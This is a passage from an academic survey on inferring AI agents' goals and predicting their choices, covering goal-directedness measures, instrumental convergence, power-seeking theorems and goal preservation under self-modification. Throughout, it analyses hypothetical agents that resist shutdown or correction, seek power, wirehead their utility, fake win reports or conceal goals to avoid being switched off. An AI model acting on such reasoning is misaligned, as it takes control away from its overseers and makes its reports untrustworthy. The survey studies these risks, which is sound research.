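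Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the description of a human we would consider reasonable is more complicated than this, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable description has to separate the bias in each price from what the person really wants, which can't be done from the prices alone. The claim that the reasonable description is more complicated is a conjecture, because defining "reasonable" precisely would already come close to solving the problem.

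One critic replied that the shortest program for a person's policy may itself consist of that person's planner and reward function R. A search for short programs would then find the right pair before any description that treats the policy as a single block. This is possible, but the search would still favour the right pair over the one with both planner and reward negated only by the length of two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's preferences and often agree. They infer that people share assumptions about what others want and the mistakes they make, which can't come from observation alone.

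In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong distinguishes between two reasons for attributing preferences to people, to predict what they will do and to give them what they want. If we only want to predict the courier, whether its reward is R or −R matters only if its planner changes. If somebody improved the planner, a rational courier would carry on as before, but an anti-rational one that learned to pick the highest reward would start taking the slow road on clear days. The description without preferences gives no prediction for situations its rule doesn't cover, such as a closed road.

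### Comparing agents with devices

Every behaviour fits some goal, but some behaviour is much easier to explain with a goal than without one. Researchers have tried to measure this difference, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can treat a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict it.

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation. A *device* follows a rule that connects its inputs to its outputs, while an *agent* chooses whatever serves its goal. If both kinds are equally likely before we observe anything, then

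P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Each probability on the right is a weighted average over many possible agents or devices.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a gridworld with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent wants one of the balloons and takes a best step towards it except for occasional errors, whose rate is unknown. A device reacts only to its last move and to what is in front of it. This gives 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, so there are more than 200 trillion different rules. The odds for some of the paths they tried were:

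| Path | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The roundabout path is strong evidence of a goal because the blue balloon is hard to reach, and a simple device would be unlikely to get there. When the triangle headed towards one balloon and then turned towards another, it counted as an agent if the calculation allowed for changes of goal, and otherwise as a device.

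This method can't detect a goal that isn't on the observer's list. A triangle that wanted to stay close to the walls would count as a device, because the list contained only the four balloons. The method also has to choose between agent and device when neither explains the behaviour well, as with the random path. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) notes that the method must start with well-defined classes of agents and non-agents. Adding every possible goal to the list would bring back utility functions made to fit the behaviour, so the result would depend on each goal's weight.

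Orseau and colleagues consider a general version that includes every goal and device that a program can describe, with less weight for longer programs. But a program that computes what an agent would do also describes a device. The device explanation is therefore at most a fixed amount longer than the agent explanation, however much the system behaves like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs for long running times, which weakens this effect.

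### The maximum-entropy measure

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better than chance we can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a particular goal. Their model of an agent can have any level of competence, but is otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice, the model picks action a with probability

P_β(a) proportional to exp(β · EU(a)),

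where β sets the level of competence. This is Ortega and colleagues' rule for an agent whose default is to choose every option equally often, with β in place of α. The one difference is that β can be negative, which makes the model favour the worst action. For a choice between n actions, the *maximum-entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, is

MEG = max over β of the average of log P_β(a) − log(1/n),

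where the average covers the actions that the system really takes, and the logarithms are natural.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The mouse knows where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1, the model fits best when it also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, which happens at β = log 2. The average log probability is then

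0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.

Guessing at random gives log(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. The same formula gives scores for other mice, and for a different candidate goal, turning left:

| What the mouse does | MEG for getting cheese | MEG for turning left |
|---|---|---|
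| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always turns left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |

A mouse that always turns left finds the cheese half the time, but assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help us predict its movements. It gets the maximum score for goal-directedness only if we let utility depend on those movements. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any policy without randomness gets the maximum score this way, so they recommend measuring goal-directedness towards things other than the system's own actions. A language model's actions are the text it writes, so they say that measuring its goal-directedness towards that text would not be very informative.

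The scores for getting cheese don't distinguish a mouse that always seeks it from one that always avoids it, because β can be negative. An observer could make the score negative for any mouse that does worse than chance. This would show that the mouse avoids cheese, but not whether it dislikes cheese or wants it and plans badly, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

If the goal is unknown, the observer can try many utility functions and take the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues did this in a gridworld where the agent had to reach a goal region beside a cliff while the wind sometimes blew it off course. As they enlarged the region, the best policy's score for the true goal fell, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of trying. The highest score over many utility functions stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the region, so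 its behaviour fitted a narrower goal than the one it was optimising.

The measure also doesn't always distinguish what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a target only through certain intermediate variables, the agent scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. An agent pursuing a goal for next week will therefore also appear to be pursuing whatever that goal requires tomorrow.

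A low score may just mean that the observer didn't think of the right goal. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid having to name one. They compare the probability of getting a policy by drawing a reward function at random and finding a nearly optimal policy for it with the probability of getting the same policy by drawing policies at random. In small artificial environments, policies that scored higher on this comparison tended to keep more states within reach and to stay put less often. They also trained a classifier to distinguish language models that had received feedback on one token per text, on ten, or on every token. It ranked the models correctly on a new set of texts, but this shows only that it could detect how they were trained, not that any of them pursued a goal.

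MacDermott and colleagues warn that their scores apply only to the situations in which someone has measured the agent. If a lamp always hangs above the cheese, a mouse that goes to lamps and a mouse that goes to cheese will get the same score for both goals until somebody moves the lamp.

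## Predicting choices when the agent's goal is unknown

All these measures need a record of the agent's behaviour. An AI system that hasn't been built yet has no such record, and its goal may be unknown too. An observer can still predict its choices by spreading probability over the utility functions it might have, working out which option each function favours, and adding up the probabilities for each option. If one option gets most of the probability, it is a good prediction.

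Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any goal would lead an agent to prefer staying in existence, gathering resources, becoming more intelligent and keeping its present goals. These are *instrumental preferences*, meaning preferences for things because they help to achieve something else. For example, an agent can't make paperclips or calculate digits of pi if it has been destroyed. The claim that agents with very different goals would share many such preferences is known as *instrumental convergence*. Bostrom combined it with the view that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. He thought the two together outlined an argument that superintelligent AI would by default be a catastrophe for humanity.

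### Useful to have and rational to pursue

Bostrom claims that things like resources would help an agent achieve most goals, and that most agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Gallow objects that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Being a billionaire might help him do what he wants, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Some people have told him that acquiring resources would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligent agent. He replies that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so their response assumes knowledge of desires that are supposed to be unknown.

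Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually have several goals. Money would help him with many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe therefore has to show that AI systems would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it, not just that they would find power useful.

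Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that whether an action helps with a goal depends on what the agent would do instead. Acquiring an extreme amount of resources rather than none would help with almost any goal, but agents rarely face that choice. The worrying choice is between an extreme amount and a moderate one, and for many goals the extreme amount helps no more than the moderate one. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner store is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million.

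Bostrom's examples are mostly open-ended goals, such as calculating digits of pi, which could use any amount of resources. Sharadin sees no reason to think that most possible goals are like this. Even an agent with an open-ended goal might do better to pursue a moderate amount of resources, since seeking an extreme amount is harder and can fail in more damaging ways. These examples are enough to refute the idea that every goal favours gathering resources without limit, but to find out how many goals do, we need a way to count them.

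### Drawing the utilities at random

Gallow predicts the choices of Sia, an imaginary superintelligent agent, when we have no idea what Sia wants. He gives every possible world a random utility. Each world's utility has the same expected value, is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it, and is independent of the other worlds' utilities. He also treats Sia's act as part of the world, so two different acts never lead to the same world. This lets Sia care about the act itself. If Sia loves calculating pi, for example, it might not want to stop in order to conquer anyone.

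Under these conditions, given any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. The difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of random amounts, each as likely to be above average as below, so the difference is as likely to be positive as negative. If Sia's only options were to seize the world's energy supply or to dance, we should assign each a probability of one half.

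The odds can change when there is a third option. If an act leads to one world for certain, its expected utility is simply the utility of that world, which could be very high or very low. If an act could lead to many worlds, its expected utility is an average of many independent draws, and the high and low ones tend to cancel out. When the utilities follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of an act's expected utility is

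σ · √(Σ P_A(W)²), summing over the worlds W.

To be the best of three, an act usually needs an expected utility well above average, and acts with a wider spread get there more often. They are also the worst of the three more often, which is why they have no advantage over a single rival. In Gallow's illustration, Sia has a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of choosing each of three acts. We get the same figures if the acts have one, two and four equally likely results:

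| Worlds the act could lead to | Spread of its expected utility | Chance that Sia chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| One | σ | 38% |
| Two | 0.71σ | 33% |
| Four | 0.5σ | 29% |

Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources or developing technology generally leaves less to chance. Becoming more intelligent may leave more, because Sia can't foresee what it would choose afterwards. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

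He also proves that Sia has at least a 1 in 2^(n−1) chance of choosing any given act out of n, whether or not the utilities follow a bell curve. Sia has an even chance of preferring that act to each of its n − 1 rivals, and learning that it beats some of them never makes it less likely to beat the next. The minimum is therefore 25% with three acts and 12.5% with four. An act that spreads its probability thinly over very many worlds comes close to this minimum. Its expected utility is almost exactly average, so Sia chooses it only when every other act is worse than average.

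### Choices that lead to more choices

These results cover single decisions and complete plans. When Sia makes several decisions in a row, it can favour waiting. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day for five days. It can take the day's prize, which ends the game, or wait, but it has to take the fifth prize if it gets that far. Four of its five possible plans begin with waiting. A resolute Sia, which keeps to the plan it chose at the start, is equally likely to choose each plan, so it has an 80% chance of waiting on the first day. A sophisticated Sia, which decides afresh each day, compares the first prize with the best of the others. The first prize has a one in five chance of being the best, so this Sia also has an 80% chance of waiting.

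The fact that a dead agent has no more choices doesn't imply that Sia will try to stay alive. Gallow's counterexample is a game of Russian roulette. In each round, Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or pull the trigger, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. With a limit of five rounds, Sia has six plans, and five of them begin with pulling the trigger. A resolute Sia that is equally likely to choose any plan will therefore probably pull the trigger. A sophisticated Sia is more likely than a resolute one to take the safe option, but it will probably pull the trigger too.

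Sia is biased towards options that could lead to more choices, even if they might also lead to none. Gallow doubts that this bias would make Sia want to eliminate humanity, because other agents tend to force decisions on us and a world without them might offer fewer choices. Gallow's model directly supports only one item on Bostrom's list, keeping one's present desires, which Sia is more likely than not to do in many decisions.

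### Power as a set of attainable lotteries

Other researchers have looked for a single thing that agents with unknown goals would want, and have usually called it power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power using a decision tree that ends in a finite number of outcomes. At each point in the tree, the agent can still obtain a set of lotteries by following different plans. The larger this set, the more power the agent has.

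Tarsney's *random agent* has a randomly drawn utility function, maximises expected utility and breaks ties at random. The draw treats all outcomes alike, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely function. It also gives every range of utility functions some probability and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't assume the utilities are independent, and he lets different routes lead to the same outcome.

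One set of lotteries can be larger than another in several ways, and they lead to different predictions:

| How the first set compares with the second | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| Contains all of it and more | Is more likely to choose the first |
| Extends beyond it in every direction | Chooses the first with probability 1 |
| Would contain all of it and more if we relabelled the outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose the first |
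| Would extend beyond it in every direction if we relabelled the outcomes | Is more likely to choose the first |

Suppose one café serves only tea and another serves tea and coffee. If an agent is equally likely to prefer either drink, then half the time it prefers coffee and goes to the second café. The other half of the time it prefers tea, which both serve, so it picks a café at random. Overall, it goes to the second café 75% of the time. Under Gallow's assumptions, tea in one café and tea in the other are separate worlds with separate utilities. The tea-only café then offers the best of the three worlds one time in three, so the agent goes to the second café only 67% of the time.

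A set extends in every direction if it lets the agent improve on anything in the other set, whatever the agent wants. Money or computing power might make this possible by raising the agent's chance of success at anything it tries.

Gallow finds claims of this kind uninteresting. He argues that if power just means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, it is obviously useful, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney accepts that his first two results are simple, but points out that they also imply that a random agent will almost certainly accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that extends its options in every direction.

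Tarsney also argues that the results support several items on Bostrom's list. A dead agent has only one lottery, the one that follows if it does nothing. A living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival gives it at least as large a set of lotteries. Free information can't shrink the set either, because the agent can always ignore it. Tarsney acknowledges that both arguments are simplified. For instance, if an agent cares whether it is alive, doing nothing while alive doesn't give it the same outcome as being dead.

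These results are consistent with the Russian roulette case. The safe option guarantees an outcome that no player can guarantee after pulling the trigger, but pulling the trigger makes other outcomes possible, so neither set contains the other. Tarsney concedes that in most real choices, too, each option rules out something that another leaves open.

### Why no ranking by power covers every choice

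A better measure of power might seem able to rank the remaining cases, for example by averaging how probable the agent could make each event. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can predict what random agents will choose, unless we know more about how their goals are distributed. With three outcomes, the proof uses a choice between two powers:

- *Remove.* The agent rules out one outcome, and the other two each have probability 1/2.
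- *Boost.* The agent raises one outcome to probability 3/5, and the other two each have probability 1/5.

An agent that is easy to please might give two of the outcomes utility 1 and the third utility 0. One that is hard to please might give one outcome utility 1 and the others 0. Their expected utilities, if they use each power as well as they can, are:

| Utilities of the outcomes | Remove | Boost |
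|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6 |

The easily pleased agent wants to rule out the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants the best possible chance of the one good outcome. Suppose almost all random agents are easy to please, and each outcome is equally likely to be the bad one. This treats the outcomes alike, as Tarsney requires, and a random agent will almost certainly choose Remove. If almost all agents are hard to please instead, a random agent will almost certainly choose Boost. A measure of power that ranks Remove higher fails to predict the choice in the second case, one that ranks Boost higher fails in the first, and one that ranks them equally fails in both.

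We could answer this if we knew more about the distribution. For example, suppose we draw each utility independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Remove is then better whenever the middle outcome's utility is more than a third of the way from the worst to the best, which happens two-thirds of the time.

Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to make any outcome certain. An agent with absolute power can choose any possible lottery, so no position is better for it, whatever its goal. Nobody is likely to have that much power, but the ability to make nearly any outcome nearly certain would be almost as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries makes only a small difference to expected utility. If a future AI had a good chance of gaining this near-absolute power, we could predict that it would try to do so under most goals it might have, unless trying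 required a large sacrifice or it already expected to do very well.

The prediction that AI systems will seek power is much weaker if they live among many others of similar strength, as people do. Seeking power would then be risky and might rule out other things an agent could want, such as a quiet life. Tarsney also notes that one agent can have power without reducing another's. If friends ordering a pizza would each accept any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

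### Counting reward functions

The best-known theorems about power come from reinforcement learning. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, consider agents that move between a finite number of states and receive a reward for each state they visit. They define the POWER of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V_R(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for being in s now and V_R(s) is the most total reward that the agent could get starting from s, with each step of delay multiplying a reward's weight by γ. E stands for the average over possible reward functions R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. If we draw each state's reward evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay where it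 is for good or move to one other state and stay there, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the main argument with a simplified Pac-Man game. Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. Any three different rewards, such as 10, 5 and 0, can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death gets the highest reward in two of them and a fruit does in the other four, so most of the assignments favour staying alive, even though we don't know which is correct.

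Turner and colleagues prove a general result. Roughly, if the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, the first action is optimal for at least half of the rearrangements of rewards among states that favour one action over the other. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, while staying on lets it reach many states where it could settle. Most rearrangements therefore favour avoiding shutdown if the agent maximises its long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

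Even in these models, agents don't always head for the state with the most POWER. In an example from *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. But the second move is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions and the first for only one-third, because going to the higher-POWER state is usually a detour. A courier who already knows the address likewise has no reason to go through the central station just because every road starts there.

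Turner and Tadepalli extend the counting argument to agents that don't choose optimally. The argument depends on whether changing the agent's reward function, or some other setting, can redirect its choice. A Pac-Man that always picked the worst outcome would still go right for four of the six assignments, since death is the worst outcome in only two. The argument fails for a Pac-Man that goes left whatever the setting. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that more useful training processes are easier to redirect, because people will want to train agents for many different tasks.

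Thorstad objects that the theorems depend on how we count states. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, so we could easily keep dangerous agents out of the way. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would see all of Dreamland's states as much the same and wouldn't care how many there were. But the agent may also see the states outside Dreamland as much the same, in which case their number wouldn't matter either.

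This is a serious problem for predictions based on counting. If we distinguish four ways of dying in the Pac-Man example, death becomes the best outcome in two-thirds of the assignments instead of one-third, although nothing about the game has changed. Tarsney's results for cases where one set contains another avoid this problem because they don't depend on the number of outcomes.

### Whether trained agents' goals resemble random draws

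Rearranging an agent's rewards gives us a different agent. Thorstad argues that this new agent tells us little about the original unless the original could easily have ended up with the rearranged values. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he doubts that he could easily have had the opposite preference. Adding the options of blackmailing or murdering her greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. He expects the same to be true of a superintelligent AI that can learn values and has had reasonably good training.

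As evidence, he describes asking GPT-4o to imagine being superintelligent with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it said no and gave moral reasons. That answer is good evidence that the model could recognise a terrible plan, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would pursue if it had to act.

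Turner and colleagues accept that some rearrangements are more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they worry that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli, like Levine, note that trained agents don't necessarily pursue the reward used to train them. Gallow assumes random desires only for the sake of argument, and thinks it a fair concern that training an agent for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task. Tarsney doesn't argue that real goals are random either, but points out that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

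Trained agents' goals probably don't resemble random draws, but this can make the agents easier to predict, because the observer can apply the same method to a narrower range of goals. Suppose we know only that training has left the courier wanting either to deliver parcels on time, to reach addresses quickly or to visit as many addresses as possible each day. All three goals require a working vehicle, so we can predict with some confidence that the courier will keep its battery charged. Whether it would also resist being switched off at night depends on whether it cares about tomorrow's parcels, which we would have to learn from its training or behaviour.

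## What an agent prefers for its own future goals

Predicting that the courier will keep its battery charged assumes that it will still have the same goal tomorrow. But a software agent may be able to rewrite its own goal, or to accept or refuse an update from its operators. These are choices too, so we can try to predict them from expected utility. Omohundro and Bostrom expected almost any agent to keep its goal, and their reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

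1. The agent judges a change of goal by its present goal, just as it judges any other action.
2. A future self with a different goal will usually do less for the present one.
3. So the agent will usually prefer to keep its present goal.

Suppose an update would make the courier care only about saving fuel, so that it always took the slow route, which uses less. The present courier assigns that route a utility of 0.70 and the fast one 0.94, so by its reckoning the update would lose 0.24 on every parcel. The present courier will refuse the update unless it gets something worth more in return. It doesn't matter to the present courier that the updated one would be satisfied with the slow route, because it wants punctual parcels, not satisfaction.

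A smaller update might raise the value of late delivery from 0.4 to 0.6. The courier would still take the fast route over the slow one, so it loses nothing from the update unless it also expects to choose between the shortcut and a certain late delivery. The updated courier would then turn down the shortcut, which is worse by 0.1 according to its present utilities. How strongly an agent resists a change therefore depends on the choices it expects to face.

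Changing a goal can be the best way to achieve it, so *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* overstates the conclusion when it says that an agent intent only on maximising its utility function will never take an action that it expects to alter that function. In an example from Gallow, Sia wants only to push the left of two buttons as many times as possible, but pushing either button makes it want only to push the other. If Sia has three pushes, starting with the left button gives it two left pushes in total. Starting with the right button preserves its goal but gives it only one. A commenter on the LessWrong post *a timing problem for instrumental convergence* suggests a more practical exception. An agent that wants paperclips might change its goal if people would otherwise discover that goal and switch the agent off.

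### A choice between two prizes

To see how often an agent would keep a goal that we don't know, Gallow again draws Sia's utilities at random. Sia first decides whether to keep its desires or change them, and then chooses prize *a* or prize *b*. If it changes its desires, it will choose *a*. Sia may also care whether its desires have changed, so there are four possible worlds:

| | Prize *a* | Prize *b* |
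|---|---|---|
| Sia keeps its desires | Available | Available |
| Sia changes its desires | Certain to follow | Ruled out, since the new desires favour *a* |

Keeping its desires would let Sia choose the better of two worlds, while changing them would lead to a third. Gallow concludes that Sia is more than 50% likely to keep its desires. If the utilities of the three worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, each world is equally likely to be the best, so the probability is 2/3. If keeping its desires let Sia choose among ten worlds instead of two, the probability would be 10/11.

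If Sia cares only about the prize, it never has a reason to change its desires. When it prefers *b*, it has to keep its desires to get *b*, and when it prefers *a*, it will get *a* whether or not its desires change.

Gallow expects the same thing to happen in many other decisions, but he doesn't estimate how often Sia would face such decisions. He also accepts that an agent inclined to keep its desires may not let people shut it down to change those desires. He doesn't think it follows that the agent would try to eliminate humanity, since people might also help it get what it wants.

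### Three ways to judge a change of goal

Gallow's Sia foresees what it would do with new desires and judges the result by its present ones. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compare this kind of agent with two others. In their model, the agent does two things at each step: it acts in the world, and it chooses the utility function that it will use from the next step on. It can choose any function at any time, and nothing directly rewards or punishes it for changing. The value of a plan is

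Σ γ^k · u(history up to step k), summing over future steps k,

where u is between 0 and 1, and γ again gives later steps less weight. The three agents differ in which u they put into this formula and in how they expect their future selves to act.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for playing well. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that good play is worth an average of 0.6 per move by the original function, careless play is worth 0.1, and γ is 0.9. A constant amount per move is then worth ten times that amount in total. Counting from the next move, the agents compare these values:

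| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects future moves to follow | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present plan | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present plan | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The plan its future self will prefer | 6 | 1 |

The *hedonistic* agent switches to the new utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that no other policy is better by the agent's own standards, since the new function gives it the highest possible utility whatever happens. After switching, it has no reason to play good chess. At worst, it cares only about surviving to keep enjoying its utility, which could make it hard to stop. Or it might not care whether anyone shuts it down.

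The *ignorant* agent is indifferent to switching goals because it doesn't realise that a switch would affect its later actions. It might switch by accident or damage its own circuits. Everitt and colleagues expect this kind of agent from designers who treat an agent as separate from the world it acts on.

The *realistic* agent refuses to switch because its future self would win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally according to its original utility function. It can still rewrite itself in harmless ways, such as making its code faster. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already shown that an agent won't modify itself if it requires a strict gain to do so. Everitt and colleagues' theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

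The theorem applies only to situations that the agent's own choices lead to. A commenter on the LessWrong post gives the example of an agent that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone. Its best plan is to collect materials and then make the paperclips. If killing couldn't increase the number of paperclips at the second step, the agent loses nothing by dropping its goal of not killing at the first. An observer can therefore assume that the agent will avoid changes that would make its actual choices worse, but not that every part of its goal will survive.

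Even a realistic agent might tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the agent's utility function would stay the same and only the information going into it would be false. Everitt and colleagues also warn that a realistic agent will resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong utility function. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning.

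A utility function alone isn't enough to predict what an agent will do when it can change its goal. The hedonistic and realistic agents start with the same function and make opposite choices. If neither could modify itself, they would play the same chess, so an observer couldn't use a record of their games to tell them apart.

### The timing objection

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goal. They distinguish *means-rationality*, taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing ends for good reasons. The usual argument for goal preservation relies only on means-rationality, which they say an agent doesn't violate by dropping a goal. Before it drops the goal, it hasn't yet failed to take the required means to it, and afterwards the goal is no longer its own.

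In one example, simplified here, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She paints all day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she stops painting, but by then she no longer wants a blue wall.

A critic replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue at that moment and keeping that goal is a necessary means to finishing the wall. Southan and his co-authors anticipated this reply. They accept that it is normally irrational to ensure that you will lack the means to your goal, but make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. The critic answered that the irrationality lies in failing to take the necessary means, and that Marian fails to take them while she still has the goal, even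 though the wall is left unfinished only later.

In another exchange in the LessWrong discussion, Southan and a critic disagreed about whether an agent can fail at a goal it has abandoned. In their example, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. The critic counted one failure if she abandons the goal and none if she keeps it, and concluded that she should keep it. Southan counted no failures in either case, because she no longer has the goal when she turns down the slice.

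If Ronya maximises expected utility by her present utility function, we should use the critic's count to predict her choice. Her function assigns a number to each complete history, including what happens on Tuesday, and the history in which she refuses the cake gets a lower number whatever she wants by then. Southan's count describes an agent that cares about a goal only while it has that goal. Such an agent could exist, and it would be indifferent to losing its goal if the loss had no other effects. A hedonistic agent, which Southan said his argument wasn't about, would instead seek an easier goal.

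The objection is therefore about what rationality requires, and it doesn't change the prediction about realistic agents. Southan agreed that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and said that the argument "isn't a prediction about what an agent will do". But the objection does show that the first premise is a substantial assumption, because an agent that has a goal today may not judge the future by that goal.

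One critic thought AI systems would probably judge the future by their present goals, because people roughly do, current systems seem to do so a little, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it depends on future AI resembling people or present systems, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion that holds for almost any superintelligence.

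### Self-modifying agents that make mistakes

The theorem about realistic agents also assumes that they always find the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use the same model but relax this assumption. Their *ε-optimiser* chooses actions whose expected utility is at most ε below the best available. If it can modify itself, its expected loss from step t onwards, compared with keeping its original policy, can be as large as about

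min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

The second term is the most utility that any agent could get. If ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, that maximum is 10, and the limit on the loss grows like this:

| Step | Largest expected loss from that step onwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.4 |
| 45 | 10 |

The loss can grow because the agent gives less weight to later steps. At step 1, the agent counts a loss at step 21 at only 12% of its size, so a loss of 0.82 counts as about 0.1, which is within its margin of error. It may therefore adopt a policy that will perform badly later. An agent with the same margin that couldn't modify itself would never lose more than 0.1 from any step onwards.

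At step 1, the agent considers even losing everything from step 45 onward a small mistake, but it is a serious one for designers who care about the long run and included γ only to make the calculation manageable. A lower γ makes the possible decline faster.

Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong information. Such an agent may perform badly from the start, but the limit on its loss doesn't grow over time, and being able to modify itself doesn't raise that limit. The agent rejects any change that looks worse by its own nearly correct standards, so its errors don't build up. With γ again at 0.9 and a maximum of 10, the limits are:

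| What is wrong | Limit on the loss | Limit if ε is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility function, by up to ε at each step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Beliefs, by up to ε in the probability of what the agent perceives next | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |

A similar limit has been proved for an agent that discounts the future too heavily, but the limit can still be large. Suppose the discount factor γ should be 0.99, but the agent uses 0.9. It can choose a utility of 1 per step for the first seven steps, or a utility of 1 per step from the eighth step onward. With γ = 0.9, these options are worth 5.2 and 4.8, so the agent takes the first. With γ = 0.99, they are worth about 7 and 93.

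If an agent has several of these faults at once, the limits add up, and only the part due to imperfect optimisation grows. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do so badly. They assume that the agent can modify itself without restriction and that nobody corrects it. They also suggest studying agents whose mistakes are random, as in Ortega and colleagues' model, where large errors could be rare. Still, an observer who knows an imperfect agent's current goal should be less confident in using it to predict what the agent will do after it has rewritten itself many times.

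The limit on the loss from using a wrong utility function is useful only if the function is nearly right in every situation. The courier's operators left breakage out of its utility function, so a broken parcel that arrives on time counts as 1. If that parcel is really worth 0 to them, the error is 1, and the limit on the loss is twice the most utility that any agent could get.

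## Coherent pursuit of a wrongly specified goal

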